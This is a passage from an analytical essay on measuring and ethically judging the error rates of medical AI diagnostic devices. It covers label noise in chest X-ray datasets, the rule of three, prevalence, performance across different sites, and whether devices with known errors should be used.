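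Better software would fix only part of the problem, because a report and an X-ray can support different labels. In the Cambridge study, the two radiologists also labelled the written reports without seeing the images. They agreed well on what the reports meant, with κ between 0.80 and 0.94. But 469 of the 794 findings marked present on the images (59%) were negative according to the reports, and 245 of the 618 findings present in the reports (40%) were negative on the images. People did all of this labelling, so text-mining mistakes cannot explain these mismatches.

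The senior radiologist who reviewed the disagreements attributed many of them to clinical history. The doctor who wrote the report knew why the patient had come in and could use that to decide whether a white patch was an infection or something else, but the radiologists who labelled the images could not. Doctors may also leave out findings that seemed unimportant at the time. Labels taken from different sections of the same report can differ too. For 735 X-rays from a Boston hospital, labels from the detailed findings and labels from the summary agreed at an average κ of only 0.31.

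The choice of reference standard can change which device looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a group of models for atelectasis twice, by their performance against the image labels and against the report labels. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. A hospital that bought the top model on one list could get one that is mediocre on the other.

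These problems affect Deng's experiment too. Yang and colleagues took most MedMNIST labels directly from the source collections, and the archive that supplied the chest X-rays has released neither its reports nor its text-mining program, so outsiders cannot check those labels against what the radiologists wrote. A model that matched every label in that archive would also reproduce the program's mistakes, including any case where it read "no pneumonia" as pneumonia. Evaluations of products on the market can have the same weakness. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* tested ChestEye, a commercial program, against labels that other software had extracted from the reports of chest specialists in São Paulo.

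Medical records contain wrong diagnoses, which is a further difficulty for software that works from them. Kristiansen, Kristensen and colleagues (2022), in *Erroneous data*, collected examples from Denmark, whose health registries have an excellent reputation. In the Danish diabetes registry, 12% of patients did not have diabetes. In a registry of congenital heart disease, 36% of the diagnoses were in the wrong category. A study in 20 countries found that 62% of people registered as having chronic obstructive pulmonary disease did not have it.

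A wrong diagnosis in a record can do harm both during training, as a wrong label, and when the device is in use, as a wrong input. Kristiansen and colleagues point out that even a perfectly trained program can give the wrong output for a patient whose record contains a false diagnosis. No training procedure can remove these operational errors, because the fault is in the patient's record.

Patients find some of these mistakes when they read their records. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, sent a survey to 136,815 patients and received 29,656 replies. One in five of those who had read a note reported a mistake, and 40% of these patients considered it serious. The true share could be lower, because people who had found a mistake may have been more likely to reply, or higher, because patients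 cannot spot every error in a doctor's notes.

Large amounts of data can average out random mistakes, but many mistakes in medical records are systematic. *Errors in the EMR* (Morreim, 2025) describes American health plans that receive more money for sicker patients, which gives them a reason to add diagnoses. Doctors also copy old text into new notes, so a fever can stay in the record after the patient has recovered. Morreim cites an analysis of 23,603 hospital notes in which staff had typed 18% of the text in a typical note and copied 46% from elsewhere. A model trained on such records can learn exaggerated diagnoses and outdated findings as if they were facts, and a test on similar records would count the resulting wrong answers as correct.

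### Deng's case against test data

Even with perfect labels, an evaluator needs cases that the device has not learned from. Deng rejects the usual practice of holding back part of the archive for testing. Deng argues that leaving out a labelled case can misplace a boundary between the cells around training images, an error that the developer already has the data to correct. In Deng's view, a developer would want to train on every case for practical use, and holding some back serves no purpose once a method can fit them all. Deng adds that nobody can properly define test data, and that "what is not definable has little use for reasoning".

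The point about wasted data has some merit. The standard split of the chest X-rays reserves 33,652 of the 112,120 images (30%) for validation and testing. If a disease is rare, those images may include much of what is known about it, and a company that releases a model trained on only the other 70% gives up any accuracy the reserved images could have added.

A developer can test on a case and still use it to train the final model. In cross-validation, the developer divides the archive into ten parts and trains ten models, each on a different nine of the parts. The developer counts each model's errors on the part left out of its training, then trains the final model on the whole archive. The error rate from the ten tests is only an estimate of the final model's error rate, and it applies only to patients like those in the archive. Cross-validation also takes about ten times as much computing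 as training one model, which matters for a method that Deng describes as slow on large data sets. A more direct approach is to finish the model, stop changing it and count its errors on patients who arrive afterwards. The developer can still use all the old data for training, as Deng wants.

The objection about definition is weaker. A test case is a labelled case that played no part in building the model, and the developer's records can show whether a case qualifies. Deng may mean that nothing in an archive marks some cases as natural test cases, which is true. Developers therefore usually pick test cases at random, so that they represent the rest.

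Deng also divides errors into the "known-known", which have already happened, and the "known-unknown", which "may never happen". He places the errors of fully trained devices in the second group. But patients need to know how likely such an error is. The nearest-neighbour program with one wrong label in ten had no training errors, yet it made errors on 1,000 of 10,000 new patients. All of these errors were "known-unknown" when its training ended. Without testing it on unseen cases, nobody could have distinguished it from a device that would make errors on ten.

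### What no errors in 1,000 patients can prove

Suppose a device makes no errors on a random sample of n new patients. Its operational error rate p may still be above zero, because a device with a small error rate can get through a short test by luck. The chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

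(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the result is known as the rule of three. For 1,000 patients the limit is 0.3%, so a device that makes no errors on 1,000 new patients could still be wrong about 300 in every 100,000. Lowering the limit to 30 in 100,000 would take 10,000 patients without an error.

The rule does not work for training cases, because it assumes that the device had a real chance of failing on each case. Deng's model made no errors on about 78,000 chest X-rays, but the developer had kept training it on them until it made none. Dividing three by 78,000 would give a limit of fewer than four errors per 100,000 patients, and the lookup table that misses every new case of disease would have the same limit.

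When a device is tested on new patients, the n in the rule for missed cases must be the number of patients who have the disease. If 1% of patients have it, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten who do. Even if the device catches all ten, the exact formula shows that it could still be missing 26% of people with the disease. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, an evaluator needs about 300 people with the disease and no misses, which at this prevalence means testing about 30,000 patients. Evaluators often save work by adding extra people with the disease to the sample. This is a sensible way to measure sensitivity, but the share of positive results that are correct in that sample no longer reflects ordinary practice.

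Small numbers of patients can also make a device look worse than it is. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe how a Copenhagen hospital introduced a program for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. The program got the first patient wrong, and the team members were surprised at how sceptical they became. In an earlier test on outside data, it had been wrong in 13% of cases. At that rate, there is a 13% chance of an error on the first patient and a 75% chance of at least one in the first ten, so the first error was little evidence against the measured rate. Lenskjold and colleagues also ask whether every error counted in such a rate is a mistake, because experts can disagree about the same knee X-ray.

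### One device with several error rates

A patient needs more than a single error rate to understand what a result means. The table shows results for an imaginary device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two settings. In a screening programme, 1% of the people tested have the disease. In a specialist clinic, where other doctors have picked out the likely cases, 20% have it.

| | Screening, 1% have the disease | Clinic, 20% have the disease |
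|---|---|---|
| People tested | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Have the disease, flagged | 900 | 18,000 |
| Have the disease, cleared | 100 | 2,000 |
| Do not have it, flagged | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Do not have it, cleared | 89,100 | 72,000 |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged people who have the disease | 8.3% | 69% |
| Cleared people who have the disease | 0.11% | 2.7% |

The device is wrong about 10% of people in both places, but in screening only about one in twelve of those it flags has the disease. Healthy people are so numerous there that the 10% who are falsely flagged far outnumber the true cases. In the clinic, more than two-thirds of flagged patients have the disease. However, the false omission rate in the last row, which is the share of negative results that are wrong, is about 24 times as high in the clinic as in the screening programme.

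A patient who hears that the device is "90% accurate" could easily take this as a 90% chance of having the disease. The patient needs the figure for the result they received, in a group with roughly their own risk. In symbols, with sensitivity S, specificity C and prevalence P, the chance that a positive result is right is

S × P / (S × P + (1 − C) × (1 − P))

so nobody can calculate it without knowing P.

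A developer can also trade one kind of error for the other by changing the score at which the device raises an alarm. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers letting software sign off normal X-rays in Britain without a radiologist. Developers have pushed sensitivity above 99% for this purpose, but specificity then falls to between 28% and 67%, so the software would flag between 330 and 720 of every 1,000 people with normal X-rays. That many false alarms may be acceptable if a radiologist reads all the flagged X-rays, as happens now, and the software only removes some of the others from the radiologist's workload. The false omission rate then matters most, because nobody looks again at an X-ray that the software has cleared.

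Averages can hide the errors that matter most. Gitau gives the example of a program that recognises typical plasma cells but misses an immature-looking type that is most common in aggressive myeloma. Because the typical cells far outnumber the others, the program's overall sensitivity could still look excellent.

### Other hospitals, scanners and patients

If prevalence differs between two hospitals, the same result means different things at each, even when sensitivity and specificity are the same. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also differ. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven standard image networks on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested each trained version on all four. The table gives the results for one network, DenseNet161, averaged over six labels such as pneumonia and "no finding". The scores use the same ranking measure as Yang and colleagues, on which guessing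 gives 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on Stanford | Tested on Boston | Tested on Maryland | Tested on Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | **0.848** | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| Boston | 0.501 | **0.879** | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| Maryland | 0.516 | 0.652 | **0.921** | 0.723 |
| Spain | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | **0.944** |

Every network in the table did well on data from its own hospital, but the Boston network did no better than guessing on data from anywhere else. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since the collections used different text-mining programs. But Stanford and Boston used the same program, and models trained at either hospital did very badly at the other.

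These were research models, and their performance fell more than usual. *A new era of precision diagnosis and treatment for lung cancer* puts the typical loss at 0.10 to 0.15 on this scale when scanners, laboratory methods or patients change. But two of the seven networks trained at Stanford scored higher on the Spanish X-rays than on Stanford's own.

A model's alarm threshold can fail at a new site even when the model still ranks patients fairly well. Rafferty and Rajan set each threshold using X-rays from the collection the model was trained on and left it unchanged elsewhere, as a hospital that installs a finished product might. One model trained in Maryland had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 76% there. In Boston its sensitivity rose to 99.9% and its specificity fell to 0.1%, so it reported nearly every finding on nearly every X-ray. Adjusting the threshold locally would have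 corrected some of this, but someone would first have had to measure the problem with local cases.

Differences between the X-ray collections help explain such failures. The researchers trained another network to tell which collection an X-ray came from, and its average sensitivity was 98.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scanners, image processing and printed markers leave traces unrelated to disease, which a network can use as shortcuts. Boston's collection, for example, comes from intensive care, where breathing tubes and chest drains are often visible, and a model may learn to associate the tube with the illness. A developer who tests only on held-back X-rays from the same hospital will mistake the use of such shortcuts for the ability to detect disease.

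The researchers also found that models performed worse for age and sex groups with few patients in the data. Only 6.3% of the Spanish patients in the study were under 40, so an overall error rate for that hospital would be a poor guide to the error rate for 25-year-olds.

Balancing the training data by age and sex may not be enough, because two patients of the same age and sex can have very different images. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* proposes software that would compare each patient's image with the device's training and test data before the device is used, and warn the doctor if the image is an outlier. In effect, the doctor would learn whether the published error rate applies to that patient. The idea's value depends on finding a measure of similarity that predicts errors.

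Error rates also change over time at a single hospital. Morreim writes that performance can deteriorate for reasons that include changes in doctors' habits, in how common a disease is and in who operates the scanners. A software update may be enough to change the rate, since two otherwise identical scanners can differ because of their software. Reports of an operational error rate should therefore give the date, place and patient group.

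### Results from routine care

Medical AI can perform worse on ordinary patients than in research tests. The 2026 review *AI‐Augmented Hematological Signatures for Equitable Detection of Hereditary Hemolytic Anemia Carriers* covers 85 studies of programs that use blood samples to detect carriers of inherited anaemias. In 58 of them, researchers used carefully prepared samples and left out poor ones. Only 12 studies used samples as they came from clinics, where staining can be faulty and transport can take more than six hours. Sensitivity was 3% to 7% lower in all 12.

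In a study in Yemen, for instance, sensitivity was 86.2% on clinic samples and 91.5% on research samples. In one in Somalia, the figures were 82.3% and 89.1%. Out of 1,000 carriers, the Yemeni program would miss 138 at the clinic rate and 85 at the research rate, and the Somali program would miss 177 and 109. In both cases, about 60% more carriers are missed at the clinic rate.

Losses are smaller on other tasks. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, also from 2026, pools studies of programs that predict whether treatment before surgery has eliminated a tumour. Sensitivity averaged 77% on data from the developers' own sources and 73% on outside data, a difference that could be due to chance.

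In screening for diabetic eye disease, *From validation to public health impact* reports an average sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89% across 34 real-world studies, although results varied with the camera and the country's income level. These figures cover only photographs good enough to grade. If one photograph in ten could not be graded, and the clinic did nothing more for those patients, the program would detect about 85% of the people with the disease.

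The best-known failure of a product in wide use involves a program from the records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes an independent evaluation at a large academic hospital, published in 2021, which found that the program missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Checks of this kind are still rare. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review of research on medical AI, found tests at outside or multiple sites in only 5.5% of the publications it analysed.

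A hospital can run its own test before relying on a device. *TRIAGE* describes silent deployment, in which the program runs on real patients as they arrive but doctors do not see its outputs. The hospital later compares the outputs with what the patients turned out to have. Because doctors do not see the outputs, they cannot change a diagnosis to match them. The sample also includes the blurred images and incomplete records that a curated collection leaves out.

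Silent deployment still requires a reference standard for every patient, including those the device clears, and testing the cleared patients is usually what makes counting errors expensive. In the screening example above, follow-up tests on the 10,800 people flagged would uncover all 9,900 false alarms. The 100 missed cases would be scattered among the 89,200 people who had been told nothing was wrong. If the hospital fully examined 1,000 of those people at random, it could expect to find about one missed case.

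## Known error: whether it is wrong to use a device whose mistakes have been identified

Under premise 3 of Deng's argument, nobody should use a device on patients if it is known to repeat its mistakes. If a hospital re-examines 1,000 patients whom its device has cleared and finds one missed case, it knows more about the device, but under this premise it may have to stop using it. If the premise bans every device with a known error, it is wrong, because it rewards companies and hospitals for not looking for errors. A weaker principle is much easier to defend: nobody should leave a known error in place if they could correct it without doing greater harm. But that principle protects patients only if somebody also has a duty to look for errors.

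### Knowing of a case, a kind or a rate

Premise 3 relies on Deng's distinction between "known-known" errors, which have happened, and "known-unknown" errors, which may never happen. This distinction treats knowing about an error as a single thing, but a hospital can know at least three different things about an error. Suppose a hospital uses a program that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia.

| What the hospital knows about | Example | What it can do |
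|---|---|---|
| A case | The program cleared an X-ray taken on 3 March, and the patient had pneumonia | Call the patient back and send the X-ray to the developer |
| A kind of case | The program often misses pneumonia hidden behind the heart | Ask radiologists to check that area themselves |
| A rate | The program misses 6% of patients with pneumonia | Decide whether to use the program and how far to trust a negative result |

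It can know any one of these without the others. A single missed case could be a fluke or the first sign of a pattern, and the 6% figure doesn't show which patients the program will miss.

"Known-known" describes knowledge of individual cases, which matters least to future patients because the program won't be reading the X-ray of 3 March again. They have more reason to worry about which kinds of case the program gets wrong, and how often. If 1,000 people with pneumonia come to the hospital next year, the hospital can expect the program to miss about 60 of them. None of these errors has happened yet, and any particular one may never happen, but some almost certainly will.

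Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be blamed for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it. She falls and breaks an arm. Some philosophers hold that John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that an event of exactly that kind might result. Others think it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. A company that has measured a 6% miss rate for pneumonia meets both conditions, since it expects missed pneumonias even though it does not know which patients will be affected. It therefore foresees errors that Deng would class as ones that may never happen.

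### Reasons to treat known errors as worse

Medical ethics has long included a duty not to harm patients, usually called non-maleficence, and how serious a breach is depends partly on what the doctor knew. A doctor who prescribes a drug knowing that the patient is allergic to it does something far worse than one who had no way of finding out. A doctor who relies on a device knowing that it has repeatedly failed on X-rays like the patient's is closer to the first case than the second. But the knowledge has to bear on the patient being treated, and knowing that the device got one archived image wrong usually doesn't.

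People also tend to care more about identified victims than about statistical ones. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, retells a story by the economist Thomas Schelling. If a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation to keep her alive until Christmas, the post office will overflow with donations. If Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax and a few more people will die preventable deaths, hardly anyone will give money. People dispute whether this preference is justified, and *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims* concludes that reasonable people can differ.

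Even if identified people have a stronger claim, that gives premise 3 little support. The person in the stored X-ray is identifiable, but the device can no longer affect that person's care. The people it will fail next year are statistical victims, whether or not the developer has a list of its earlier mistakes.

The exception is an error known in advance to affect identifiable people. Żuradzki discusses an example adapted from the philosopher Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second has a 0.999 probability of protecting each child completely, so about 1,000 children will die. Frick holds that a choice is wrong if someone could complain beforehand that it was not justifiable to them. On this view the second vaccine is better, since any child could reasonably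 prefer a tiny risk of death to certain paralysis. But if doctors know that the second vaccine fails only in 1,000 children with a particular genotype, and know who they are, those children are certain to die if it is used. Their complaint is then the strongest, and the first vaccine becomes the right choice, even though the expected number of deaths from the second is the same in both versions.

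Żuradzki finds this unconvincing and adds a third version, in which the vaccine fails in carriers of a rare gene but nobody has tested the children for it. Frick's answer then depends on whether the test is cheap and simple. Żuradzki objects that whether a decision is right could then depend on how willing the decision-maker is to find out who the victims are. Premise 3 has the same problem, because a company can avoid having known errors by not looking for them.

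A better argument for strictness is that a device's errors can fall entirely on one group. Imagine a program that misses 500 out of 10,000 people with skin cancer. If it misses people at random, each of the 10,000 has a 5% chance of a false all-clear. But if the 500 are every patient with very dark skin, those patients have a 100% chance and everyone else has none. The program doesn't benefit them, and a false all-clear may leave them worse off than no test, because they stop looking for the cause of their symptoms.

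*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* defends the intuition that the total expected harm is not all that matters. For example, a repairman can stop a gas leak in a factory, but he would have a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman would lead to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas to ten, yet a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to impose so much risk on one individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk suggests that exposing people to risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair system that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each of them also gets to drive. Misses that all fall on one group could not pass this test, but randomly spread misses could, because each patient accepts a small risk of a miss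 in return for a better chance of early diagnosis.

This is a good reason to keep the program away from the patients it fails, but a much weaker reason to take it away from the other 9,500. The unfairness also begins before anyone discovers it, and a list of individual mistakes may not reveal it, because finding it requires comparing error rates between groups. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, observes that many such biases are detectable only at a high level of statistical abstraction. The figures needed for this comparison are scarce. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 13 of 43 recalled AI devices had reported clinical studies, of which one gave results by sex and two by age.

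### Three versions of premise 3

These arguments support different rules, and premise 3 could mean any of the following:

- Strict: nobody may use a device with any known error.
- Correctable: nobody may leave a known error in place if they could correct it without causing greater harm.
- Disclosed: a known error is tolerable if users have a warning and the device's benefit outweighs the error.

Deng gives the strict version, that using devices with "known operational errors" is unethical. The demand that developers be able to retrain a device when new errors appear is closer to the version based on whether errors can be corrected.

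Ordinary medicine does not follow the strict version. The leaflet in a box of penicillin warns of allergic reactions that can kill. Żuradzki points out that doctors vaccinate newborns against some serious but non-fatal diseases while accepting a remote chance of fatal side effects. Diagnostic tests have published false-negative rates, each based on actual patients whom the test missed in a trial. The programs that screen for diabetic eye disease have an average sensitivity of 94%, so they miss about six in every 100 people who have it. Companies also routinely release software with a list of known defects. A hospital that followed the strict version consistently would give up most of its drugs and all of its imperfect tests, including those that save many more people than they harm.

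Philosophers face the same difficulty with risk in general. Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights. If every increase in risk violates someone's rights, nobody may drive in a town where other people live, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that so strict a right "would make human society impossible". A threshold would help, but Nozick saw no principled basis for one in a tradition that regards stealing even a penny as a violation. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, also rejects an unqualified right against risk, because it would drastically restrict everyone's freedom, but denies that imposing risks on others is therefore unobjectionable. The encyclopedia suggests a right that other considerations can sometimes override. For medical AI, this means that a known error doesn't settle whether a hospital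 may use a device, but the hospital owes patients a good reason for using it.

Deng has a fair reply to the comparison with medicines, which is that a developer can retrain a program but a chemist cannot stop penicillin from causing allergic reactions. This supports the correctable version, which also matches how people judge medicines. A manufacturer who knowingly leaves a removable contaminant in a vaccine does wrong, even if the vaccine saves thousands of lives.

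The clause about greater harm is needed because correcting an error takes time, and a retrained program may make mistakes that the old one did not. Suppose a known fault leads to two missed diagnoses a month, while the device catches ten illnesses a month that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the hospital switches the device off for the six months it takes to correct the fault, it prevents 12 missed diagnoses but leaves 60 other illnesses unnoticed. The hospital should keep the device running, warn its doctors about the fault and press the developer to correct it.

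Corrections can take a long time. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports 182 recalls of AI devices in the United States, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. When the study ended, 108 of the 182 recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall does not prove that a faulty device is still in use, but these figures suggest that a right to correction would do little without a deadline.

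The correctable version is not enough on its own, however, because a program that missed half of all pneumonias would satisfy it as long as nobody knew how to improve the program. The disclosed version excludes such a program if it does more harm than good. It also draws on autonomy, another principle of medical ethics. Corfmat, Martineau and Régis (2025), in *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, note that many Western jurisdictions require free and informed consent to any medical examination or treatment. A patient who doesn't know that a test often misses a disease cannot sensibly decide whether to ask for a second test.

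A warning's usefulness depends on its content. A doctor who knows that a device may miss pneumonia behind the heart can check there. Knowing that the device is wrong in 2% of cases helps a hospital decide whether to buy it, but is of little use to a doctor treating a particular patient. Some patients, such as those who arrive unconscious, cannot use any warning.

Hatherley argues that disclosure can even make patients less safe. The argument is against requiring clinicians to tell patients whenever they use machine learning, but it also applies to known errors. If a risk is small, clinicians have no duty to disclose it. If it is substantial, the hospital should reduce it before using the system, or not use the system. Asking the patient to accept the risk moves responsibility away from the developers, regulators and hospitals that could have dealt with it, and lets them avoid accountability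 when something goes wrong.

This is a convincing objection to disclosure as a substitute for correction. It is less convincing for substantial risks that current methods cannot remove but that are still worth taking. Surgery has many such risks, and surgeons are right both to operate and to tell patients about them. The correctable and disclosed versions therefore work best together. The developer corrects what it can and warns users about the rest, and people use the device only if its benefit justifies the remaining risk.

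### An untested device and a tested one

As with the two companies compared earlier, the strict version lets a hospital use an untested device but not a tested one. Suppose devices A and B do the same job, and both match every label in their training data. A is untested, while B's developer tried it on 10,000 new cases and recorded 200 errors.

B's error rate is about 2%, and probably between 1.7% and 2.3% for patients like those in the test. A's error rate could be 0.1% or 20%. If the hospital thinks 1% and 9% are equally likely, it should expect A to make 5,000 errors in 100,000 patients, compared with 2,000 for B. Even if the hospital guesses that A is as accurate as B, B is the better choice, because doctors can learn from its 200 recorded errors where to be careful. Better scanners or an excellent earlier model from the same company could be good reasons to expect A to be more accurate,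 but the absence of recorded errors is not evidence of accuracy if nobody has looked for them.

Suppose A and B contain copies of the same program, so they would give every patient the same answer. Under the strict version, the hospital may use A until somebody notices that the programs are identical, and must then stop, although nothing has changed for any patient.

A defender of the strict version could answer that knowledge matters morally, as the example of the allergic patient shows. Knowledge does affect how much blame a person deserves for a harm. But a hospital choosing between two devices has to ask which is likely to harm fewer patients. Because it knows that it is ignorant about A, choosing A would knowingly expose patients to a risk of unknown size.

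Even a large harm may not be obvious. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* compares substances that each cause about five extra cases of disease among 1,000 exposed people. One raises the rate of leukaemia from 1.0% to 1.5%. Researchers can detect this increase, but they cannot tell which five of the 15 patients fell ill because of the substance. Another raises the rate of lung cancer from 10.0% to 10.5%, and researchers cannot distinguish this increase from chance. As a rough rule, population studies reliably detect only increases of about a tenth or more in the existing rate. If a common fatal disease has a lifetime risk of around 10%, something that kills one person in 100 could therefore go unnoticed, although the limits usually proposed for acceptable risk are nearer one in 100,000 or one in a million. A device that occasionally missed a common disease could do a lot of harm without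 anyone seeing a change in the hospital's death rate.

Following Deng's advice against setting test data aside would produce something close to Device A. Devices with little testing are also common. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, most products on the market have no forward-looking study of whether they help patients.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised in the United States. Manufacturers had recalled 17 of the 218 devices without a clinical performance study (7.8%) and 13 of the 505 with one (2.6%). Much of this gap may reflect other differences between the devices. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that a typical device with no reported problems had a 4.9% chance of being recalled within a year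 if it had no study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. Both estimates were very uncertain. Lee and colleagues, using an overlapping set of devices and a different method, found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of error. They include hardware faults, and a device that nobody checks may never be recalled. Still, neither study supports the idea that a device is safer because its developer has recorded no errors.

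### The incentive not to look

Under the strict version, a company can improve its prospects by testing less. The chance that a device gets through a test without a recorded error is (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula behind the rule of three.

| True error rate | Patients tested | Chance of no recorded errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 51% |
| 2% | 100 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.005% |

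A terrible device tested on three patients is more likely to reach the market than an excellent one tested on 1,000, and a company that tests nobody will have no errors to report.

Counts of known problems often depend on how hard people look. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* reviews studies of blood clots in patients with serious head injuries. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they tested only for a clinical reason, in 15.1% of a group given a routine scan on the seventh day, and in 20.7% of a group scanned twice a week. These were different patients, so their actual rates of clotting may also have differed, but ranking the hospitals by known clots would probably have put the most careful one last.

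The economists Polinsky and Shavell study a milder form of the problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). In their model, firms can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because it may not have done the research. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm has to publish bad news as well, so research is worth less to it and it does less. Compulsory disclosure makes better use of the information firms gather, but they gather less of it, so either rule can be better for society.

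Firms in this model still gain something from research under compulsory disclosure, because they can set a price that suits the risk. The strict version would give them a much stronger reason to avoid research, since they would lose the whole market over a single recorded error. Polinsky and Shavell also find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect if firms must compensate every injured customer, whether or not the firms were careless.

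There are signs of similar behaviour in cyber insurance. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident, and bury the findings of investigations because they could become evidence of negligence. The paper predicts the same with AI. A company's knowledge of a defect can count against it in court, so this incentive would exist to some extent even without the strict version.

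### Adding a duty to investigate

The obvious reply is that a company should not profit from ignorance it has chosen. Most philosophers agree that culpable ignorance is no excuse, or at least not a complete one. Holly Smith calls an act that causes one's own later ignorance a "benighting act". In the treadmill example, John might have thrown away the operating booklet without reading it, or ignored a sign above the button. He did not know he was about to hurt Mary, but he should have. A developer who ships device A untested is in much the same position.

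Philosophers disagree about when such ignorance is culpable. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two views. On one, people are culpable only if they were aware they ought to inform themselves. On the other, they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A company that cancels a test for fear of the result would usually be culpable on both views. A small clinic that has never thought of checking its software might be culpable on neither.

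Some deliberate ignorance is acceptable. Criminal defence lawyers rarely ask their clients whether they did it, because they want to preserve deniability (Luban, *Contrived Ignorance*, 1999). *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that lawyers and doctors can sometimes be justified in not finding out whether a client or patient is truthful, and that ignorance is culpable when the decision to remain ignorant is unjustified. It is hard to see how patients benefit from a developer's ignorance of its device's errors. The best justification is cost, since measuring how often a device misses a rare disease can take tens of thousands of patients. A duty to investigate therefore needs limits, such as a minimum number of patients and a list of groups to include.

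Any limits will leave gaps. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that compulsory disclosure would clearly be desirable if governments could perfectly control how much firms investigate, but regulators know too little to do that. American rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how well a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. Similarly, a rule that required tests only on adults would let a company avoid learning how its device works on children.

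Suppose the duty works anyway, and every developer has to test its device on 10,000 fresh cases. Device A can no longer reach patients untested, which removes the most absurd consequence of the strict version. But B is still banned because of its 200 errors, and almost every other device would be banned too. A device would need a true error rate below about seven in 100,000 to have even a 50% chance of making no errors in the test. Training cannot achieve this if the irreducible error is, say, 1%, because even the best possible program will make about 100 errors in 10,000 cases.

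Retraining would not prevent a ban. B's developer could add the 200 cases to the training data and remove those errors, but the duty to investigate would also apply to the new version. Testing it on another 10,000 new cases would reveal more errors, though perhaps fewer, and the device would be banned again. The developer could avoid this only by testing on fewer patients, so the rule would again reward developers for not looking for errors. The strict version therefore bans nearly every device if it includes a serious duty to investigate, and favours untested devices if it does not.

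The correctable version can be combined with the same duty. Suppose B's developer studies the 200 errors and finds that 120 come from the 2,000 X-rays taken with portable scanners at the bedside. The error rate is 6% on portable X-rays and 1% on the other 8,000. The developer should confirm the pattern on new cases, because anyone who searches through 200 errors is likely to find some pattern by chance. If it holds, hospitals can use the device on ordinary X-rays straight away, with the 1% figure on record, while the developer tries to reduce the errors on portable ones.

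The developer still has some reason to avoid finding errors, because correcting them costs money, but it no longer risks losing its whole market over a single mistake. Whether hospitals should stop using the device on portable X-rays in the meantime depends on what they would do instead. A hospital with a radiologist on duty can have the radiologist read them, but one with nobody to read them at night might do more harm by switching the device off than by keeping it on with a warning about the 6%.

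## Human error as the comparison

A hospital that switches off a device because of its known errors still has to diagnose its patients, and the clinicians who take over also make mistakes. Defenders of imperfect devices use this fact in three arguments. The inevitability argument is that no system can be free of errors, so nobody should demand one. This is true but settles little. The parity argument is that AI is acceptable if it errs no more often than clinicians do. This is a reasonable starting point, but it often rests on the wrong comparison. The net benefit argument is that waiting for a device with fewer errors also harms patients. This is the most convincing of the three, provided that someone has shown that the device improves care.

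### What overlapping symptoms prove

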